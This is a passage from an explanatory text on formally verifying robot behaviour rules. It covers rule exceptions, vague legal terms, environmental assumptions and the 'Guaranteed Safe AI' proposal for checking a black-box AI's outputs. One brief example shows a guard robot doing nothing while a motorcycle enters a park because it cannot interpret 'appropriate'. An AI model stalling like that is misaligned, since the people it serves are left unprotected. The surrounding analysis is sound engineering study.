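Even with "in which case" after every "unless", researchers disagree about which exception comes first. Getir Yaman and colleagues give a rule for a firefighting drone: when the camera starts, sound the alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case go home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C. Suppose it is 40 °C and nobody is nearby. Their semantics checks the last exception first, so the drone doesn't have to do anything. Under the nested reading, the temperature is only an exception to going home, so the drone must sound the alarm. For the curtain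 rule, both readings give the same result in all four cases because the last exception restores the original response.

The two readings give different results when someone amends the curtain rule. Townsend and colleagues suggest another exception for when the lights are off at night, because nobody can see in then. If the designers add "unless the lights are off, in which case open them" to the end of the rule, the new exception works when the robot checks the last exception first. Under the nested reading it has no effect, because it applies only to undressed, highly distressed users, for whom the robot already opens the curtains. Putting it before the distress exception is worse, because the robot would then refuse a distressed, undressed user whenever the lights were on. Under this reading, the designers have to merge the two exceptions into "unless the user is highly distressed or the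 lights are off".

The order can also matter for safety. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot that guides patients through rehabilitation exercises. When a patient stops, it waits a minute and shows the next exercise, with three nested exceptions:

1. If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
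2. If it has already encouraged them, ask on a screen how they want to continue.
3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

If a patient completes every repetition but hurts a knee, the third exception is never reached, so the rule requires the robot to show the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. Checking the rules alone would therefore not show that the robot responds properly to a serious injury.

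### How the cases grow

Every new yes-or-no circumstance splits each existing case in two, so *n* circumstances produce 2ⁿ combinations. Two circumstances give the four rows in the table above, ten give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. A committee that spent one minute on each of the last group would need about two years without a break. Circumstances with more than two values grow faster still. Assadi and Inverardi estimate distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, each with three levels, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. (They count up to 243 possible rules because each combination could have any of three results.)

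A chain of exceptions is much shorter than a full table. With *n* exceptions it needs only *n* + 1 verdicts, so eleven verdicts cover all 1,024 combinations of ten exceptions. But under the nested reading, the default response applies to all 512 combinations in which the first exception is absent. The people who wrote the default probably imagined only a few of those combinations.

A program can list the combinations and show people the surprising ones, but it cannot decide which verdict is right. Even working out what the rules imply can be slow. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of such rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every rule set.

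### Whether the list can ever be complete

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing remarked that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. His example is a traffic light that shows red and green together because of a fault. Stopping might seem safest, but it could cause some further difficulty later. Turing was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because no rulebook covers their conduct. He accepted that no such rulebook exists, but denied that the conclusion followed.

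The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why lawmakers face this problem. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly undecided. People who ban vehicles from a park want peace and quiet, but until a child arrives with an electric toy car, they have not considered how much quiet they would give up for the child's pleasure. Somebody has to choose when the case arises. On this view, the curtain committee had to make a new decision about distressed users because there was no existing answer for it to overlook.

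John McDowell goes further in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), arguing that a good person's understanding of how to act cannot be captured in a code. However carefully someone writes the code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong, even though the writer has not changed their mind. McDowell draws on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to argue that even continuing a number series depends on shared human practices, so we should not expect a formula to settle every ethical question.

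Jonathan Dancy bases his particularism, defended in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), on the claim that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The user being undressed is a reason to keep the curtains closed by day, but perhaps not at night with the lights off. If the user is in distress, their privacy still matters even though the robot opens the curtains, so a designer might look for a way to protect it as well, such as offering a dressing gown first. Writing both exceptions with "unless" hides this difference because it gives them the same form.

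In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that there can be principles even if reasons depend on context, because a principle can mention the context. For example, being undressed might count against opening the curtains only if somebody could see in. They also defend default principles, which refer to defeating circumstances in general instead of listing them. A default principle for the robot might be "if the user asks, and nothing else about the situation defeats the request, open the curtains". This is short and may well be true in every case, but a model checker would need an atomic proposition for "nothing defeats the request". Deciding when that proposition is true is the original problem, so a default principle is more useful to a carer with good judgement than to a robot.

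Townsend and colleagues agree with the philosopher John Horty, who notes that nobody has ever produced a satisfactory rule with all its exceptions built in, and doubts that people could learn or use one. They suggest that stakeholders stop refining a rule when further changes would no longer increase their confidence. This is practical advice, but the stakeholders may be confident because they all failed to think of the same case.

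A bounded task is more promising. If a robot can only open the curtains or leave them closed, and its rules use only three propositions, there are eight cases, and a committee can settle them all in an afternoon. The list is then complete for that vocabulary, but the vocabulary may still lack a proposition, as with the labelled traces that no rule could separate. Before a proposition about the lights was added, a calm, undressed user in a dark room and one in a bright room had the same description but deserved different verdicts. No proof can rule out more such pairs, although long experience with one task in one building can make it likely that few important ones remain.

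### Complete rules and sufficient conditions

People often run together two claims about rules:

- No finite set of rules gives the right verdict in every case.
- Nobody can write a useful condition under which an act is acceptable.

The arguments of Turing, Hart and McDowell support the first claim, but the second does not follow from it. A complete rule for the curtains needs a condition that is true in exactly the cases where opening them is right. A sufficient condition only has to be false whenever opening them is wrong, so it can exclude any doubtful case. "The user asks, is fully dressed and is calm" leaves most of the hard cases undecided, but it probably covers most requests. Hart himself thought rules work well in plain cases, and wrote that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless…' is still a rule".

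A particularist can still object that any such condition has exceptions, such as a stalker waiting outside with a camera. This shows that the condition is not sufficient in every conceivable world, but the designers only need it to be sufficient where the robot works. They can add "nobody dangerous is watching the window" to W, the facts about the world that their argument depends on, and ask how often that assumption is false. The result is only a conditional guarantee, as it was in the argument about the 83-metre gap.

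Sufficient conditions are most useful when doing nothing is harmless. If the robot leaves the curtains closed whenever it is in doubt, the user is annoyed and can ask a carer to open them, but somebody may die if it does nothing when in doubt after a fall. The designers therefore also need to specify which doubtful cases require a call to emergency support.

### What the designer can do

Designers can restrict the setting. Townsend and colleagues have another rule, to close the curtains when dressing the user, with an exception for rooms on the third floor or above. In a two-storey care home, nobody needs that exception. Each yes-or-no circumstance that the setting fixes halves the number of combinations. De Sanctis and colleagues' rule language restricts the setting with a scope, such as "training time", outside which a rule does not apply. Their nine rules cover one robot that helps patients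 with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. The guarantee no longer holds if someone moves the robot elsewhere, so the designers also need a way to detect that.

Another approach is to add a final "else" that hands every unlisted case to a person. The robot could open the curtains for a dressed user, refuse if the user is undressed and calm, and call a carer in any other case. The "else" only catches cases that the robot can distinguish from the listed ones. It would miss the stalker, because the request looks ordinary to the robot's sensors. Handing over also has exceptions. The dressing robot can reach a support team by voice or video, but one of its draft rules allows a video call about a distressed user only if the user is fully dressed. Handing over also adds to W the assumption that somebody will answer. The robot could ask the user instead. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous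 agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman, 2025) proposes resolving conflicts between norms through this kind of interaction.

The designers can also verify a weaker goal that does not depend on a complete list of exceptions. "Whenever the robot refuses to open the curtains, it explains why" can be written as G((asks ∧ ¬opens) → explains). Later exceptions may change how often the robot refuses, but the designers will probably still want this formula to be true. It is much weaker than "the robot opens the curtains when it should", since a robot that refuses every request and explains why satisfies it. If the designers can only verify goals that are too weak to justify using the robot, they may have to abandon the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancellation a valid outcome when stakeholders cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities.

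## Making vague terms precise enough to check

The curtain rule uses "undressed" and "highly distressed" as true-or-false conditions, but a user in a short bathrobe is neither clearly dressed nor clearly undressed, and distress comes in degrees. The designers have to decide how to classify such cases before they can check the rule.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

An ambiguous term has more than one meaning. For example, "distance" in a traffic rule could be a distance in space or in time. Once the designers know which meaning is intended, they can remove the ambiguity by using a more specific term, such as "gap in metres".

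A vague term has borderline cases. German law, for example, allows drivers to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle they are passing. Driving 40 km/h faster clearly qualifies and driving 1 km/h faster clearly doesn't, but 8 km/h is hard to classify. More accurate measurement would not help, because a driver can know both speeds exactly and still not know whether the difference is substantial.

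A term such as "gold" has open texture because, however carefully people define it, they may later meet a kind of case that the definition does not settle. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who introduced the idea in 1945, thought that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, which he described as "something like possibility of vagueness" (Ogleznev 2022, *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*).

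New technology could make the phrase "a person is on the floor" ambiguous, even though it seems clear enough today. For example, somebody might invent an inflatable cushion that slides under a fallen user and slowly lifts them. The designers of R3 had no reason to consider whether a user on a half-inflated cushion is still on the floor.

Waismann contrasted such terms with mathematical ones, whose definitions settle every case in advance. The atomic propositions in a model are like the mathematical terms, because the designers specify exactly which states make each of them true. Open texture therefore causes no difficulty during model checking, but it does when somebody has to decide which state of the model corresponds to the user on the cushion.

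Hart brought the idea of open texture into legal philosophy. He distinguished a term's core of clear cases from its "penumbra" of doubtful ones. In his example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, a car is in the core of "vehicle" and roller skates are in the penumbra. Ogleznev notes that doubtful cases like roller skates are familiar, whereas Waismann had in mind barely imaginable ones, such as a cat that suddenly grows to nine feet. Legal writers after Hart often use "open texture" for ordinary vagueness as well.

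Technical words can also be vague. *The open texture of 'algorithm' in legal language* (Baldini and De Benedetto, 2024) discusses a case in which the first-instance and appeal judges used contrasting notions of "algorithm".

### How common such terms are

Guitton and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, tried to measure how much of a law is open-textured. They use the term very broadly, to cover ambiguity, vagueness, missing detail and contested concepts. The study had 26 participants. In its main experiment, 20 law students worked in pairs on four European legal texts, with about 5,000 words for each pair. They listed a word as open-textured if they answered yes to any of four questions:

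| Question | Examples |
|---|---|
| Is there more than one quantity associated with the word? | Month, periodically |
| Does it include a broad spectrum of meanings? | Secured, appropriate behaviours |
| Is there no agreement on a single definition or standard? | Terrorism, freedom of expression |
| Does it represent a value or presuppose one? | Liberty, economic welfare |

Guitton and colleagues measured the students' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the students worked alone, the average was only 0.24. Each student then saw the words that only their partner had listed and decided which to add, and the average rose to 0.70.

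The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because accepting a partner's suggestion is easier than finding the same word independently. Guitton and colleagues tested for careless acceptance by comparing how often the students gave each of the four questions as their reason in the two rounds. The shares hardly changed, which suggests that the students thought about their answers, but they may still have deferred to their partners.

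The students also rated each word from 1 (slightly open-textured) to 5 (highly). When both partners had listed a word, their ratings differed by an average of 1.1 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. Guitton and colleagues consider this difference small, but two people choosing ratings uniformly at random would differ by an average of only 1.6 points.

Finally, they counted the clauses that contained at least one listed word, using the students' final list and an earlier list by four people:

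| Text | Four-person list | Students' list |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 61% | 65% |
| Law Enforcement Directive | 63% | 68% |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | 70% | 74% |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 41% | 54% |
| All four | 59.9% | 65.9% |

These figures may overstate how much of the law cannot be formalised. Guitton and colleagues chose texts in which they expected many open-textured words, and the students' list includes "month" and "any", which a programmer can handle. But requiring agreement among the students may also miss some difficult terms, since one person's doubt can be enough to start a lawsuit. Counting every word that any student listed raised the share for the GDPR to about 75%.

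People are slow at finding vague terms in regulations. *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes using large language models to find them, though someone still has to decide what to do with each term.

### Setting a threshold

The simplest solution is to replace the vague term with a number. The University of Texas at Austin's *Taming Vagueness in Formal Applications*, a short teaching text, rejects "the line must shut down if the machine gets hot" as a factory specification, but accepts a version that requires a shutdown if the compressor's internal temperature exceeds 150 °F. A model checker can use this condition, and the limit is clear to everyone.

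An exercise in the same text shows the drawback with a rule that only "rich people" may invest in a risky fund. The rule's author could reasonably have meant people with a net worth above $10 million, a net worth above $100 million or an annual income above $1 million. A designer who picks one makes the rule precise, but people who disagreed about who is rich can now disagree about the number.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, had to make many vague terms precise when they wrote German traffic rules in LTL. They took "substantially higher speed" to mean 10 km/h faster. A German court had used this figure for trucks, and they applied it to cars because they had no other. They found no usable figure for "dense traffic", in which the law lets drivers pass on the right, so they defined it as eight or more other vehicles within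 20 metres.

Esterle and colleagues then tested their rules on recordings of real traffic. In the German recordings, drivers failed to keep a safe distance about 8% of the time, a much higher rate than an earlier study had found. They attribute the difference to the one-second reaction time in their calculation. The 8% therefore depends on how the researchers defined "safe" as well as on how people drove.

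A threshold works best when an authority has already set it, or when small differences near it do not matter much. Otherwise, designers should at least check how much their results change when they move the threshold.

### Using two versions of a term

Designers who cannot justify one exact threshold for a vague term may still agree on the clear cases. They can then write two precise versions of the term. The sufficient version is true only when the term clearly applies, and the necessary version is false only when the term clearly does not apply. In borderline cases, the necessary version is true and the sufficient version is false.

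Which version to use depends on what the designers want to prove and where the term appears. Take a rule of the form "if A, then B", where both terms are vague:

- To prove compliance, they show G(Aₙ → Bₛ), with the necessary version of A and the sufficient version of B. The system then clearly does B whenever A might apply.
- To prove a violation, they show F(Aₛ ∧ ¬Bₙ). At some point A clearly applied and the system clearly did not do B.

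If neither formula is true of a trace, the result is "undecided". These results show the designers which cases their definitions leave open. A single threshold would have classified those cases without flagging them.

The largest example is a project by the German Aerospace Center with a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems. Westhofen and colleagues describe it in a paper in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022). The team identified more than 160 rules in the German road traffic regulations that matter for highway driving and formalised 111 of them (69%). Most of the others only define terms.

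The lawyers first clarified the rules' terms where they could. The engineers then built a vocabulary in two layers. The bottom layer contains basic terms such as "vehicle" and "in front of", which the team assumed a car's sensors can recognise. The upper layer defines more complicated terms using the basic ones, and the rules use both layers. Because many of the terms are vague, the team wrote two versions of each rule, one to detect definite compliance and one to detect definite violations.

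One rule requires that the distance to a preceding vehicle "shall be, generally, large enough" to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. The word "generally" allows exceptions without listing them. The lawyers knew of some, such as driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic. The team therefore defined two versions of "generally":

- The necessary version is true if neither vehicle belongs to a convoy.
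- The sufficient version is true if neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 metres per second (36 km/h).

The formula for compliance uses the necessary version, and the formula for violations uses the sufficient one. For two vehicles, one behind the other, this gives the following results:

| Situation | Distance large enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No convoy, 30 m/s | Yes | Complies |
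| No convoy, 30 m/s | No | Violation |
| No convoy, 5 m/s | No | Undecided |
| Convoy, 30 m/s | No | Complies, because the exception applies |

In the third row, the vehicles may be moving off after a traffic jam, which is a recognised exception, or the second driver may be too close. The formulas treat both cases the same because the definitions do not distinguish them.

"Large enough" is harder to define because it depends on the road surface, tyres, weather and temperature. The team could define it only in part. At 100 km/h, with a one-second reaction time, 28 metres is just enough if both vehicles brake equally hard. If the first one stops dead on a wet road, the second driver needs the 138 metres from the earlier single-lane example. A designer who knew nothing about the conditions could call only distances below 28 metres clearly too small and only those above 138 metres clearly sufficient,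 and most drivers would be between the two.

The sufficient version must always imply the necessary one, and a program can also check this automatically. Westhofen and colleagues imagine an engineer who forgets the convoy exception in the sufficient version of "generally" and writes only "the speed is above 10 metres per second". A fast convoy would then satisfy the sufficient version but not the necessary one, and the formulas could classify the same driver as both complying and violating. A program can detect this mistake, but not an exception that the lawyers overlooked. If they overlooked one, the formulas may report a violation where a court would find none.

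The rules used more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 could not be fully formalised, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. These terms left 38% of the 111 formalised rules incomplete, because a single unfinished term can affect several rules. The team created simulated traffic scenarios for 26 rules and used them to test hand-built programs that detect compliance and violations. This is good evidence that the method works on real legislation, but it does not show how often the result would be "undecided" in ordinary traffic, which would matter a great deal to a manufacturer.

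Two versions work well for the distance rule because a cautious driver can always leave more room, but they work less well for the curtain rule. To comply in every possible case, the robot would have to open the curtains whenever an undressed user might be highly distressed and keep them closed whenever the user might not be. For a borderline user it would have to do both, so no behaviour provably complies. Designers need another way to decide those cases.

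### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, with a degree between 0 and 1. Assadi and Inverardi apply it to the curtain rule. In their example, the user gives each type of clothing a score for how dressed it makes her feel:

| Clothing | Score |
|---|---|
| Dress | 1 |
| Nightgown or robe | 0.8 |
| Trousers or skirt | 0.5 |
| T-shirt or blouse | 0.4 |
| Sock, hat, belt or tie | 0.1 |
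| Jewellery, sunglasses or watch | 0 |

These scores measure how far a garment goes towards making the user dressed, not the probability that she is wearing it. In winter she is more likely to be wearing socks than a summer dress, but only the dress makes her fully dressed.

The robot takes the highest score for each kind of garment, so a second pair of socks does not raise the total. It then adds the scores for different kinds and compares the total with a threshold the user has set at 0.8. A user in a T-shirt and trousers scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and counts as dressed, but a T-shirt alone scores only 0.4. Assadi and Inverardi use slightly different scores for a user in one sock and a hat and get 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.23, also well below the threshold.

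The method uses degrees of truth, but its final result is still either 1 for "dressed" or 0 for "undressed". A robe scores 0.8, which just meets the threshold, so it counts as dressed. If the user had chosen a threshold of 0.81, it would count as undressed.

Adding the scores can also give strange results. If the user puts on trousers, a sock, a hat and a tie, the total is 0.5 + 0.12 + 0.11 + 0.1 = 0.83. The robot would classify her as dressed and open the curtains, although she has nothing on her upper body except a tie.

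The robot scores distress in a similar way. It calculates how well the user's age and each vital sign fit each of their three levels. A table of rules gives each of the 81 combinations of levels a distress score of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The robot averages these scores, giving more weight to the combinations that fit the readings better. In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the result is 0.635, which is above their threshold of 0.6, so the user counts as highly distressed and the robot opens the curtains.

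They justify the cut by saying that high distress dominates above 0.6. However, 0.635 is closer to the medium level of 0.5 than to the high level of 0.8. If only medium and high combinations contribute, their averaging formula gives 0.635 when the medium ones have 55% of the weight. A cut at 0.65 would match the formula better, and the robot would then keep the curtains closed.

Fuzzy logic can combine several signs of distress, and users can set their own scores. If the robot keeps the degree of distress, it can also treat a user at 0.61 differently from one at 0.95, perhaps by asking a carer. Some responses can also be partial, such as opening the curtains halfway. But the designers have to justify the scores and the method of combining them as well as the threshold. For a yes-or-no action, the model checker uses only the result of the threshold test.

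### Letting someone judge at run time

The designers could also leave "highly distressed" undefined and let a carer, a trained classifier or a language model judge each case. The atomic proposition in the formal model then means "the judge has classified the user as highly distressed".

A checker can allow this proposition to be true or false at any step, so a result of "holds" covers every possible sequence of judgements. The designers can therefore prove that the robot always acts on the latest judgement or that it explains every refusal, but not that it opens the curtains for distressed users. If the judge never recognises distress, the robot can satisfy every formula about judgements and still refuse every distressed user who is undressed.

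The judge may also be inconsistent. Licato (2021), in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, imagines a guard robot that enforces a ban on vehicles in a park and uses a neural network to recognise them. When a group arrives on mini-mopeds, the robot sends half of them away and ignores the rest. The network was 50.01% confident that some of the mopeds were vehicles and 49.99% confident about the others, perhaps because they differed in colour or noise. The 50% threshold determined which mopeds were banned, although nobody had chosen it as the right boundary for "vehicle".

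Designers can reduce their dependence on the judge by combining this approach with two versions of the term. The robot could open the curtains for an undressed user who is screaming, keep them closed for one who is chatting calmly, and use the final "else" to call a carer for anyone in between. This avoids the contradictory demands that the two versions alone would make in borderline cases. The proof then relies on observable signs in the clear cases and on the carer's judgement only in the rest. Designers also benefit from knowing how many cases reach the carer, because a carer who gets forty requests a day may stop thinking about them.

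### Vague rules and machines that have to act

Lawmakers often want vague wording. Licato gives the example of a traffic rule to keep to the right "as far as is reasonably safe". Since no list of safe conditions could be complete, the rule leaves the decision to people who can see the road. Vagueness can also help lawmakers agree on a text when they disagree about the details. A designer who replaces "reasonably safe" with a distance from the kerb gives up this flexibility.

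A machine has to act on some reading of a rule, even if the text stays vague. In Licato's story, the owners tell the guard robot to deal with violations "in an appropriate manner". It cannot determine what would be appropriate, so it does nothing while someone rides a deafening motorcycle into the park. For the people in the park, the effect is the same as if the robot had read the rule as allowing motorcycles. In an editorial on the EU's AI Act, Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues similarly argue that organisations have to interpret the law before they can design a way to comply with it.

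This does not mean that the designers must fix one reading forever. Licato argues that a machine should compare competing interpretations and act on the one whose supporting arguments are hardest to defeat. In a later version of the park rule, devices louder than 75 decibels are banned, with "reasonable exceptions" for ethical or emergency reasons. A group wants to hold its annual charity picnic and arrives on scooters that produce 75.1 decibels. The robot could consider arguments such as these:

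| Type of argument | For an exception | Against an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | People ordinarily count charity as an ethical reason | 75.1 is more than 75 |
| Purpose | The rule protects residents' enjoyment of the park, and they enjoy the picnic | The rule exists to limit noise |
| Authors' intentions | They did not mean to stop charitable events | They meant exceptions to be very rare and urgent |
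| Similar cases | Police do not usually stop a driver for doing 75.1 in a 75 zone | An exception now may make it hard to refuse later groups |

Recording the arguments makes it easier to treat people consistently. Suppose another charity arrives on scooters the next day. If the robot allowed the first picnic because it was for charity, it should probably allow this one too. If it allowed the picnic because the event happened only once a year, it may have a good reason to refuse this time. If the robot had recorded only a confidence of 50.01%, it couldn't tell which of these reasons applied.

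The hard part is weighing the arguments. Licato accepts that no method is likely to satisfy everyone, and that some disagreements about values have no clear winner. When Licato wrote in 2021, AI could not reliably produce lists of arguments like this one. Today's language models can, but a fluent list of arguments for a reading does not show that the reading is right. If the robot weighs the arguments at run time, a proof about its behaviour is still a proof about its judgements.

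Designers can avoid this last problem by comparing interpretations before they write the formula. The argument for a 10 km/h speed difference when overtaking, for example, is an analogy with a court ruling about trucks. Designers can record this argument next to the number, and the condition given to the checker stays precise. Then, if a court later chooses another figure for cars, they know that the argument has failed and which formulas to change and check again.

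## Stating what is assumed about the environment

Whether a robot satisfies a formula can depend on the weather, the phone network, strangers and other agents, even if the formula has no vague terms. The designers need to write down what they assume about these, because a proof about the robot applies only when those assumptions hold.

### If the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds

An assume-guarantee formula has the form "if the assumption A holds, then the guarantee B holds". For the robot, one such formula is "if the phone network works, a call placed reaches an operator". With one-minute steps, a designer might write:

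G works → G(placed → (reached ∨ X reached))

If the model includes busy operators, the checker will return a counterexample in which the network works but no operator is free to answer. The designers can add the assumption that an operator is always free. Or they can have the robot redial and allow it more time, in which case they need only assume that an operator becomes free within a few minutes.

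The position of "always" matters too. In the formula above, a one-minute outage in March makes the assumption false for the whole trace, so a robot that misdials every call for the rest of the year still satisfies the formula. This version judges each call separately:

G((placed ∧ works ∧ X works) → (reached ∨ X reached))

An outage now excuses only the calls that overlap with it.

Suppose the designers prove this formula, but the network fails in 2% of falls. Out of 500 falls, the proof covers 490 and guarantees nothing about the other 10. Users may still get help in some of those 10, for example because a neighbour hears them.

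The 2% has to be a share of falls, which may differ from the share of time. If power cuts take down the network 1% of the time, and people are twice as likely to fall during a power cut, then about 2% of falls happen without a network. More assumptions also leave more falls uncovered. If five assumptions each fail independently in 2% of falls, about 48 of the 500 falls are uncovered.

### Assumptions that prove too much

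"If A then B" is true whenever A is false. A formula that is true only because A never happens is vacuously satisfied, and its truth provides no evidence about B.

The original R3 lets a robot leave an unconscious user without help, so a checker will find a counterexample to G((floor ∧ ¬responds) → F≤4 calling). Suppose an engineer removes the counterexample by assuming that everyone on the floor responds, G(floor → responds). The formula is then true even of a robot with no phone, because the assumption excludes the people who don't respond, whom the formula was meant to protect.

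Contradictory assumptions are worse because they exclude every trace. One engineer might assume that the robot is always in the same room as the user, and another that it charges in the hall every night while the user sleeps in the bedroom. The designers could then prove that the robot always calls for help, and also that it never does. Programs can detect some of these mistakes.

An assumption should also be about only things the robot cannot affect. If "works" covered the robot's own phone battery, the robot could satisfy the formula by letting the battery run flat.

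### Environments that choose from known moves

Designers often know what the environment might do but not what it will do. Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking Revisited* gives the example of a machine that serves ham or cheese sandwiches to an endless line of hungry people. Each person may like both, only ham or only cheese, so the machine could face many environments.

For an LTL formula, the designers need to check only one environment, the "maximal" one, which can make any known move at any time. Every other environment allows only some of the maximal environment's traces, so a formula that is true on all of those traces is true in every environment. The robot's designers use this approach when they draw one arrow for the user falling and another for the user not falling.

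This shortcut can fail for goals about what is possible. "The machine can always eventually serve ham" is true in the maximal environment but false if nobody in the line likes ham. The property AG EF reached is true in a model where each call may or may not be answered, because an answer always remains possible, but it is false in a home where nobody ever answers.

*Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001) studies how to check a system against all environments. An environment here is a strategy that determines, from the history so far, which of the known moves are allowed, and at least one must always be allowed. The system passes only if the formula is true under every such strategy.

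For LTL, this gives the same answer as ordinary model checking. For CTL, the check is much harder, and its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. However, Kupferman and colleagues found that existing tools work as they are, or with easy adjustments, for "always possibly" goals such as AG EF reached.

Checking all environments can be too pessimistic, because some of them react to facts that the real environment cannot see. The customers, for example, cannot see whether the ham is fresh, so their choices cannot depend on it. Kupferman and Vardi show how to exclude these environments, but checking time can then grow exponentially with the size of the system as well. For LTL, excluding them makes no difference, because an environment that cannot see the robot's plans may still cut the phone line at the worst moment by coincidence.

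Designers can also exclude environments by assumption. If the machine is in a vegetarian village, they can assume that nobody orders ham. They put this assumption in the "if" part of the formula and check the resulting formula against all environments as before.

### Agents that disobey

Researchers who check rule-governed systems often assume that every agent obeys the rules. Huang and colleagues, for example, delete all forbidden moves from the model before checking the goal. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) examines whether the goal is still met when only some agents comply. An agent may break a rule because a message about the rule got lost, because it benefits from breaking the rule, or because it is a computer virus.

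Their method labels each arrow in the model with the agent that causes it. To see what happens if only a certain group complies, it deletes that group's forbidden arrows, leaves everyone else's, and checks the goal again.

In one example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent A needs the printer and a PC, B needs the printer and a scanner, C needs a scanner and a PC, and D needs only a scanner. An agent that has everything it needs must release it all at its next turn. The goal is that every agent keeps getting what it needs.

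| Who obeys | Goal true on every trace? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Yes | D may keep one scanner, but B and C can share the other |
| A, B and D | Yes | C may keep one scanner, but B and D can share the other |
| A and B | No | C and D may keep both scanners |
| B, C and D | No | A may keep the printer |

Ågotnes and colleagues call a group sufficient if the goal is true whenever at least that group obeys, and necessary if the goal is never true without it. Here the group of A, B and C is sufficient, and the group of A and B is necessary. They define resilience as the largest number of disobedient agents the system can tolerate, whoever they are. Resilience is zero here because A alone can make the goal false by disobeying. If A leaves, any two of the other three agents are sufficient, and resilience rises to one.

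The example still assumes some obedience, because its model excludes agents who take two devices of the same type or devices they don't need. If C could take both scanners, A, B and D would no longer be sufficient.

The single-lane road with the 83-metre rule also has a resilience of zero, since any driver except the first can cause a collision by ignoring the rules. Designers who expect some drivers to disobey therefore need another safeguard, such as automatic brakes.

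If the goal must be true on every trace, the designers can test whether a group is sufficient with a single check, because obedience by more agents only removes traces. Removing traces can make a goal about what is possible false, as a new ban can, so for such goals the designers may also have to check every larger group. Deciding whether a group is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general.

Disobedience can also be a sign that a rule is bad. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that punishes some disobedience but also logs it as a reason to consider reform. The system punishes trolls too, but ignores their disobedience when considering reforms.

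### Events that are missing from the model

Suppose a faulty boiler fills the home with carbon monoxide, and the user loses consciousness in an armchair. The model has no proposition for the gas, nobody is on the floor, and the smoke alarm has not gone off, so this evening has the same description in the model as one when the user takes a nap. As with the dark and bright rooms in the curtain example, no formula can require a call on one evening but not the other.

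The designers could add a proposition meaning "something unforeseen has happened", but they would have to specify what can follow it. If anything can follow, including the robot breaking down, the checker will find a counterexample to almost every useful goal. If only mild things can follow, the designers have assumed that unforeseen events are mild. Once somebody thinks of a specific hazard, such as carbon monoxide, the designers can add a sensor and a rule for it, but somebody still has to think of the next hazard before they can do the same.

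The designers do not have this problem with hostile environments or disobedient agents. A driver who ignores a speed limit makes a transition that the rules forbid, but the model includes that transition, so the designers can write a formula about what happens next.

A proof still holds after an unforeseen event if the model includes the event's effects. For example, if the model lets the network fail at any moment, the result covers outages from causes that nobody imagined. So it is usually better to model what could happen to the robot than to list the causes. This doesn't help with effects that nobody imagined, and *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) acknowledges that it may be impossible to provide a faithful and precise enough model of the environment.

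### Guaranteed safe AI

The strongest recent proposal for proofs about AI in the open world comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing is not enough for highly capable AI systems, because testers can miss serious failures and the world changes after the tests. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

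- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier checks its outputs before they take effect. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, so most of the difficulty lies in building it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe several options, ranging from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to causal models audited by experts, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. They accept that an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may not be possible. Instead, the model can allow a set of behaviours, and the verifier has to check that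 the specification holds for all of them, much as in module checking.

A guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps and an ε of one in a million, this bound is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. Short guarantees that developers keep renewing are therefore much easier to obtain. However, ε must be estimated separately, and an estimate from past data may miss events that have never happened.

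### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain bugs, but it didn't prove that the rover would land safely or rule out a defective transistor. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so about 80% would remain even if verification eliminated all software risk.

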